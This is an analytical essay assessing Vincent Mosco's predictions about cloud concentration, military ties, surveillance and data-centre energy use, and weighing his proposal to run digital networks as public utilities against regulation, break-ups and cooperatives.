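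Market value is an imperfect guide to control of digital infrastructure, since Apple, the world's most valuable company, has done less than Nvidia, Alphabet or Amazon to build the infrastructure that worried Mosco. Apple passed Nvidia on October 30, and by mid-November it was worth $5.2 trillion to Nvidia's $4.0 trillion (Thoelcke, 2026, *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*). Investors preferred Apple largely because it had spent so little on AI, as The Straits Times explains, while Alphabet and Amazon were spending more cash than they brought in.

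### China as the only rival

Mosco considered China the only serious competitor to the United States. In the 2016 article, he pointed out that the Chinese government had included Next Internet technologies in its five-year plans and was building whole "Cloud cities", and that Alibaba had opened an office in Silicon Valley.

China is still the only country with a full set of large cloud companies of its own, but they have had little success abroad. Alibaba has 4 percent of the world market, and six other Chinese companies on Haranas's list have about 1 percent each. Chinese and Hong Kong companies fell from nearly 12 percent of the value of PwC's top hundred in 2016 to just over 6 percent in 2026, while the American share rose from 61 to 75 percent.

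The gap in AI computing is even wider. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more electricity for the same work.

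Two sites are too few to show how the two countries compare, and computing capacity is not the only factor. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model close to the best American ones of the time, despite having fewer and weaker chips. Still, Mosco did not foresee that another government could slow China down by controlling one component. He expected state investment and a huge home market to carry the country forward, but since October 2022 the United States, with Dutch and Japanese help, has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

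### What the military buys

Mosco's main evidence for military ties was Amazon's $600 million contract to provide cloud computing for the CIA. He also mentioned the company's work for the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. In the Progressive Post interview, he said governments support the technology companies because they want to watch their citizens, extend their military power and keep their economies growing.

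The contracts have become larger since then. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud work worth up to $9 billion through 2028. In July 2025 it awarded AI contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

For the companies, though, these are modest sums. Spread over its maximum of ten years, the CIA contract came to about $60 million a year, at a time when Amazon's cloud business was taking in $12 billion a year. If the Pentagon spent the whole $9 billion, four companies would share less than $2 billion a year. An early contract may have been worth more as an advertisement than as revenue, because a bank could reasonably assume that a cloud secure enough for spies was secure enough for its customers' accounts. But military spending cannot explain much of the companies' dominance today, although the Pentagon would find it hard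 to manage without them.

Drones were Mosco's main example of what the military wanted from Silicon Valley. He wrote that the military aimed to expand remote warfare "through the global deployment of weaponized drones". Drones have since transformed the war in Ukraine, where both armies use them in enormous numbers. Many are cheap and assembled in small workshops, often from Chinese parts. Mosco anticipated the importance of drones but not who would supply them. The large American companies contribute more through software and data processing, and some of their employees have objected. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. By 2025 it had dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

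### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Mosco wrote that Silicon Valley and the military were growing closer "despite the occasional spat". The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is too serious to call a spat. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created such powers mainly to protect government systems from products that an enemy might have sabotaged.

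Federal courts have disagreed about the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

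The government's argument could apply to almost any AI supplier, since they all update their models and decide what those models will refuse to do. If the argument survives, the Pentagon can threaten any of them with exclusion for insisting on terms it dislikes. The Pentagon could make an example of Anthropic because it had already signed contracts with three rivals. Mosco describes companies and the state as sharing power because they want much the same things, but in this case they disagreed and the state tried to impose its will.

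Despite the penalty, Anthropic entered Synergy's list of the top ten cloud providers for the first time in the same quarter as the appeals ruling. This is further evidence that an American technology company can grow quickly without the military's favour.

Mosco's conclusion about accountability holds up better than his premise about shared corporate and military interests. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued in a contract negotiation, without public participation, over whether the military could use a powerful tool to watch Americans. The courts provided a check, but the case reached them because a rich company had a grievance and the money to sue.

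### Surveillance by companies and governments

Mosco considered organisations that routinely collect data a greater danger to privacy than hackers, although he also described the 2015 theft of records on 22.1 million people from the American government. In his article for the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, he expected growth in "both surveillance capitalism and the surveillance state". Companies would use sensor data to improve advertising and design products, while governments would track citizens' behaviour and could adjust their benefits accordingly.

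Mosco treated corporate and military control as a single system because data collected for one purpose are available for the other. He wrote in his articles that the dominant companies cooperated with government requests for user information "more often than not". Governments can also buy data. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records gathered by phone apps, and American agencies have bought them without a warrant. In a letter made public in January 2024, the director of the National Security Agency confirmed that it buys some records of Americans' Internet use. These purchases strongly support Mosco's view, since the government can buy the data only because companies have already made them into a product.

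Cloud storage also links armies to technology companies. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. Few armies could have quickly built that much storage themselves. The next month, after the reporting and protests by its staff, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some services. The people whose calls were recorded had no power to do so themselves.

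Companies also resist governments when their business depends on customers' trust. In 2016 Apple refused an FBI demand for software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. That year WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, finished encrypting its users' messages so that WhatsApp could not read them, though Facebook continued to collect data on who was talking to whom. Mosco's "more often than not" allows for such cases, but his description of one system of surveillance makes them hard to explain.

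### Electricity and bargaining power

Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and Mosco thought their owners were using their economic power to get it cheaply. He wrote that they pressed local governments for lower property taxes, discounted power and, because their backup generators burn diesel, exemptions from pollution rules. The companies have an advantage in negotiating with any one county because they can choose among many sites.

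Mosco's figures for data centres' electricity use were badly wrong. In the 2016 article he wrote that they would use 12 percent of the world's supply by 2017, but the headline of the news story he cited gives that figure for information technology as a whole. In his other article he put data centres' current share at 3 percent, which would have had to quadruple almost at once to reach 12. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It projects about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 percent.

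One reason for the error is that centralisation saved energy. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that computing in data centres grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while the centres' electricity use grew by only 6 percent. Much of the work moved from small, wasteful server rooms to large, efficient centres. Mosco counted the environmental harm of the large centres but did not subtract the harm of the server rooms they replaced. The AI boom has since ended the period of nearly flat electricity demand.

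Mosco also claimed that connected devices and the networks joining them used more power than data centres. This was probably true when he wrote it. The International Energy Agency estimated that in 2022 data networks used 260 to 360 terawatt-hours and data centres used 240 to 340, so networks and devices together would have used considerably more than data centres. The sensors he emphasised contribute less than he implied. If each of the 21.1 billion devices that IoT Analytics counted drew one watt continuously, they would use about 185 terawatt-hours a year, and a battery-powered sensor draws far less than a watt. Data centres' use is expected to more than double by 2030, so his claim is unlikely to remain true for long.

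The worldwide percentage understates the effect of data centres in places where they are concentrated. They use about a fifth of Ireland's electricity. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American state, legislative auditors reported in 2024 that a sales-tax exemption for them had cost about $930 million in one financial year. This is good evidence for Mosco's point about taxes. The auditors did not find the same favouritism in electricity prices, because data centres were paying their share of the cost of supplying them. However, the new power plants and lines needed for further growth would probably raise other customers' bills.

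Some local authorities have begun to bargain harder. In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator ruled that large new data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio must, for up to 12 years, pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less. Without such a rule, a company could reserve far more power than it used and leave households to pay for the lines built to carry it.

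## The case for running digital networks as a public utility

Ohio's regulator could set those terms because electricity is already a public utility, an essential service that the public owns or regulates so that everyone has access. Mosco wanted governments to treat data centres and digital networks as public utilities too. He makes this proposal in the last chapter of *Becoming Digital*, after sections on breaking up the five big companies, resisting militarism, restoring privacy and guaranteeing a basic income.

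### The argument from water and power

Mosco argued by analogy. Put together from the book's first chapter and the 2016 article, the argument runs:

1. Water, electricity and the telephone became services that people could not reasonably do without.
2. A few companies gained control of them and abused it.
3. Governments regulated those companies or took them over, which made the services cheaper and more widely available.
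4. Digital networks are now just as essential, and a few companies control them.
5. Governments should therefore regulate these networks or take them over too.

Werbach (2011) explains in *The Network Utility* that American law developed the idea of a utility slowly. For centuries, ferries and ports had to serve all customers on equal terms, a duty known as common carriage. In the 1876 case *Munn v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court let the state limit what grain elevators charged, because such businesses were "affected with a public interest". Judges then argued for decades about which businesses the phrase covered. In 1934 the court decided that it meant only that there was good reason to control an industry for the public's benefit.

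The cloud therefore doesn't have to pass a fixed legal test to count as a utility. This helps Mosco, but it also means that calling the cloud a utility doesn't settle the argument. He has to show that public control would do more good than harm.

"Public control" can mean government ownership or regulation of a private company. For much of the twentieth century the British Post Office owned and ran the telephones, while in the United States AT&T was a private company whose prices regulators had to approve. Mosco never firmly chose between the two. In *To the Cloud* he asked whether computer utilities should be government enterprises or regulated commercial ones, and in 2016 he allowed for many mixtures, from local to international.

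Mosco also thought that centralisation made public control more practical. In the book's first chapter, he wrote that the Next Internet already resembled a utility "in all but ownership and control". A government can inspect a few hundred large data centres more easily than millions of scattered servers. It is still odd that he regretted the loss of a decentralised network but proposed a remedy that relies on the centralised one. His preface partly explains this, since it defines a democratic Next Internet by open access and the chance to use the network to build a better world, and doesn't mention decentralisation.

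### What Parkhill meant by "public"

Mosco traced his proposal to Douglas Parkhill's *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). Computers were then so expensive that only large organisations could afford them. Engineers had recently developed time-sharing, in which one machine switches between many users so quickly that each seems to be its only user. With a terminal and a telephone line, a customer could use a computer in another city and pay only for the time used.

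The comparison of computing with water or power predates Parkhill. Lindh (2016), in *As a Utility*, found it in a 1958 article by the computer executive Walter Bauer, who imagined one or more "super computers" in every large city. Parkhill, a researcher at the Mitre Corporation, developed the idea at book length. Werbach lists the features Parkhill expected, including charges based on use and room for unlimited growth. Parkhill also predicted computerised shopping.

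Mosco wrote in 2016 that Parkhill "chose the democratic vision" and made the case for public control of information. The evidence for this is weak. History of Information's *Cover of Parkhill's The Challenge of the Computer Utility (1966)* describes the book as exploring public, private, government and community forms, which is different from choosing one. Parkhill did write of a "computer public utility", but "public" had a technical meaning in this field. A Canadian government study, the Telecommission's *Policy Considerations with Respect to Computer Utilities* (1971), repeats his classification of systems almost word for word. It defines a public system as one that supplies customers outside the organisation that owns it, which would include Amazon's cloud.

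In *To the Cloud*, Mosco had remarked that the industry's term "public cloud", for a service open to anyone who pays, gave the word "public" "a rather limited meaning". Parkhill seems to have used the word in much the same way. He is a good source for the technical idea of a computer utility, but Mosco needed a different source for public control.

The Telecommission would have been a better source for Mosco. It compared eight policies for Canada and warned that a private company with a national monopoly on computing would probably become too powerful for the public to control. Government ownership would reduce that danger, but buying the telephone system alone would cost about $8 billion. A government monopoly could also be as slow and indifferent to its customers as a private one.

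The Science Council of Canada's *A Trans Canada Computer Communications Network* (1971) proposed a middle course. One Canadian-owned organisation would run a national data network, either as a regulated private company or as a joint venture under federal control. Any public or private organisation could then attach its computers and compete for customers. The proposal was more precise than Mosco about which part of the system should be the utility. It was not adopted, and the telephone companies built Canada's data networks instead, beginning with Dataroute in 1973.

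### What the utility would provide

In the Progressive Post interview, Mosco described how a public utility would work in practice. Governments would declare digital communication essential and guarantee everyone a minimum level of service. They might create a public service to supplement or replace the commercial social media firms. People could control the data about themselves and move it elsewhere, including to "citizen-controlled data trusts". The law would strictly limit surveillance by companies and governments, and the public could see how algorithms were built and used. Mosco gave no prices, connection speeds or budget.

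The right to move data is the easiest of these to picture. If a company stores 1,000 terabytes with a cloud provider that charges five cents per gigabyte moved out, leaving would cost $50,000. The company's engineers would also have to rewrite any software that relied on the provider's own tools. A law could ban the fee, and common standards would reduce the rewriting. Social media are a harder case, because a user who takes her photographs to a new site loses contact with her friends on the old one. To keep that contact, the two sites would have to exchange messages, as telephone companies connect each other's calls.

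In a data trust, trustees manage people's data and have a duty to act in those people's interest. Fitness watch owners could send their pulse readings to a trust, which might share them with heart researchers and refuse to sell them to insurers. But if enough owners stayed outside the trust, the manufacturer could still learn from their readings that a fast pulse predicts insurance claims. An insurer could then apply that pattern to anyone whose pulse readings it obtained. The trust would protect its members fully only if the law also restricted what insurers could use.

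Openness about algorithms works best when they are simple. Britain's liver transplant score is a formula, so doctors and patients can object to its five-year limit. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and a rejected mortgage applicant would learn almost nothing from seeing them. The bank's test results and a right to have a person reconsider her case would help her more.

Mosco's example of a public alternative, a social network, is also a slightly odd choice for a book mainly about data centres and sensors. A public social network would struggle to attract people whose friends used other networks, a problem that a public data centre wouldn't have. Scientists are obvious customers for a public data centre, and the *Nature* comment on genomics that Mosco cited itself called for a "Cloud Commons" for biological research.

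### Whether the cloud is a natural monopoly

The textbook reason for creating a utility is natural monopoly, which exists when one supplier can serve a whole market more cheaply than several could. A second set of water pipes under a street would nearly double the cost and deliver the same water.

In the 1960s many experts thought computing worked this way because of Grosch's law, which held that a computer's performance rises with the square of its cost. A buyer who spent ten times as much would get a hundred times the performance, so each calculation would cost a tenth as much, and the owner of the biggest computer could undercut everyone else. But by the end of the century, Werbach notes, computer scientists considered the law disproven. Modern data centres grow mainly by adding machines of the same kind, so doubling their number roughly doubles the capacity. Large providers still have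 lower costs, but the advantage hasn't been big enough for any one of them to take the whole market.

Computing also differs from electricity in what customers buy. Lindh reports a 2010 argument by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that cloud companies' services are not interchangeable and keep changing as people invent new uses for them. A regulator can set a price for electricity because one kilowatt-hour does the same work as another, but setting fair prices for hundreds of different and constantly changing cloud services would be much harder.

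These differences weaken the analogy with electricity but strengthen the case for some regulation, since they are partly why customers find it hard to switch suppliers. Utility law has long dealt with the power this gives suppliers, even where there are several. At the time of the *Munn* case, nine firms controlled Chicago's grain elevators and agreed among themselves what to charge.

Mosco needed only to show that customers find it hard to leave, not that the companies "act like monopolies", as he wrote in the first chapter. Difficulty leaving would justify rules on switching and fair access, but not price controls on the whole industry or a government takeover.

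### Regulation that protects the old companies

In 1964 a computer company called Bunker Ramo developed a service that let stockbrokers see prices, place trades and send one another messages. The service needed telephone lines to reach customers, but AT&T and Western Union refused to provide them because the messages made Bunker Ramo an unlicensed competitor in a business reserved for regulated companies. Western Union then launched an almost identical service. According to Werbach, Bunker Ramo complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, but withdrew the product before the commission could rule.

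The rules favoured large companies in another way. Baran (1967), in *The Coming Computer Utility*, pointed out that it was illegal to combine many users' traffic on one expensive circuit unless the users all belonged to a single company. A large firm could therefore spread the cost of a line across its offices, but small firms could not share one.

In 1971 the FCC chose not to regulate data processing. Werbach believes the industry's success over the next forty years proved the commission right. Nobody can know how the industry would have developed under regulation, but it is hard to imagine personal computing or the Web spreading so fast if an official had needed to approve each new service and its price.

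This history is a strong argument against giving cloud companies the exclusive rights that AT&T enjoyed, but a much weaker one against making them deal fairly with competitors, since a duty to carry a rival's traffic would have helped Bunker Ramo. Although Werbach praises the 1971 decision, he thinks the FCC should now consider cloud companies' policies on connection, reliability, privacy and the disclosure of technical standards. His list overlaps a good deal with Mosco's and doesn't require the government to own anything.

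Government ownership would bring back the danger. A government that had spent billions on data centres would have a reason to keep competitors out.

### Keeping the data from the government

Mosco feared government surveillance, but a government that ran the network would have easier access to everyone's records because it would no longer need to buy them or ask a company for them. The officials running the network would also find it harder to refuse their own government than Apple did over the locked iPhone.

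*To the Cloud* describes two early attempts by governments to run economies with computers. Soviet planners in the 1950s hoped that large computer systems would make central planning work. In the 1970s the Chilean government tried a more democratic version, in which workers contributed to the plans. Both systems belonged to the state, so public ownership is compatible with very different politics. But Chile's experiment ended with the military coup of 1973, and a government that builds a powerful information system can't choose who will control it later.

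In the Progressive Post interview, Mosco's answer was to combine public control with strict legal limits and citizen-run data trusts. American public libraries show that legal limits can protect privacy, but also that later laws can weaken them. Libraries belong to local governments, yet nearly every state has a law that keeps borrowing records confidential. But the Patriot Act of 2001 allowed federal investigators to demand these records in secret, and some librarians responded by deleting them as soon as readers returned their books.

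Deleting the records was safer than relying on the law, because no later government could demand what the library no longer had. A public network could apply the same principle by collecting little data and encrypting messages so that its staff could not read them. Mosco came close to this when he said any new system should be "engineered to block surveillance capitalism". He should have added government surveillance, because a public utility without these protections could easily be worse for privacy than the companies it replaced.

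### Breaking up the companies

Mosco's call to break up the five big companies seems to conflict with making them utilities. Utility regulation usually accepts that a company will stay dominant and controls how it behaves, while a break-up is meant to end that dominance. If ten small firms replaced Amazon's cloud business, regulators would have less reason to control any of them. Mosco told the Progressive Post that citizens had won both kinds of measure in the past, but he didn't explain how to combine them.

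The two can work together if they apply to different parts of a business. When the American government broke up AT&T in 1984, the local telephone companies remained regulated monopolies while long-distance calling became competitive. The Telecommission had considered a similar division in 1971, in which telephone companies would carry data but could offer data processing only through a fully separate affiliate.

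For Amazon, this would mean separating the cloud business from the retail business and requiring the cloud business to treat all customers equally. Retailers who rent Amazon's servers could then stop worrying that they were paying a competitor. But the new cloud company would be just as large as the old division, so the break-up would not reduce concentration in the cloud market.

### Militarism, privacy and basic income

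Public ownership would not make the network less military. Mosco wanted governments to sharply reduce the use of artificial intelligence in warfare against civilians. In the 2026 dispute over Claude, however, a private company asked for limits and the government rejected them. A state-owned supplier would have had to follow the government's policy unless legislators had written the limits into law.

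Mosco went further on privacy than most advocates of data rights. In 2016 he defined it as a human right to the "psychological space" that people need to become autonomous, and said it should not be a commodity. A right to control one's data usually includes a right to sell it. If privacy were not for sale, an insurer could not offer a discount to customers who wear a fitness watch. This would protect people who can't afford to refuse the discount, but it would also deny the discount to people who simply want it. Mosco didn't discuss this trade-off. In the book's first chapter he also complained that people give up their information "with no compensation", which suggests that payment would help.

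Mosco's support for a basic income grew stronger over time. In 2016 he only asked whether to reopen the discussion, but in the book's last chapter he titled a section "Basic Income Is a Human Right". Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year before any savings on existing benefits, nearly half of what the federal government spent in 2024. If the purpose is to replace wages lost to automation, the limited job losses so far do not justify spending on that scale. If basic income is a human right, the case for it does not depend on job losses, but Mosco would then need a separate argument, because nothing about the Next Internet shows that people have such a right.

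### Cooperatives as an alternative

Trebor Scholz and Nathan Schneider proposed a different form of ownership in *Ours to Hack and to Own* (2016), a collection of essays they edited on "platform cooperativism". They wanted the people who work on or use a digital service to own it and vote on how it runs. Drivers, for example, could own the app that finds them passengers. Stocksy, a stock photo agency, already belonged to its photographers.

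Platform cooperatives avoid the worst problem with Mosco's proposal, which is that the government would get the data. They also don't require a majority in parliament, only enough people willing to start a business. Their weakness is raising money. Photographers can afford a website, but a cooperative would struggle to raise the billions of dollars needed for a large data centre, so most are likely to rent their servers from companies like Amazon.

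Electric cooperatives are one way to combine the two ideas. About 900 of them supply power to some 42 million Americans. Many began in the 1930s, when private companies would not build lines to remote farms and the federal government offered cheap loans. These utilities belong to their customers but needed public money to get started. This model suits Mosco's wish for citizen control better than a government department would, and he allowed for local forms of governance.

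### Partial versions of the proposal

Mosco called the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation "an important step in the right direction". Since 2018 it has given people a right to obtain the data they have provided to a company and take it to another. The right covers a fitness watch owner's pulse readings, for example, but generally not a risk score the company has calculated from them. It applies only to individuals, so it does not help a business move its own records and software to a different cloud.

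He also praised Barcelona for involving its citizens in planning. The city's online platform, Decidim, lets residents propose and debate policies. Its software is open source, so other cities can use it. Decidim is a working public alternative to a commercial website, though only for a single purpose.

The closest U.S. measure to public-utility regulation came in 2015, when the FCC placed Internet service providers under common-carrier rules. The rules stopped providers from blocking or slowing the traffic of services they disliked. The commission chose not to regulate providers' prices, and the rules did not cover cloud companies. In December 2017, a few months after *Becoming Digital* came out, a new majority on the commission voted to repeal the rules.
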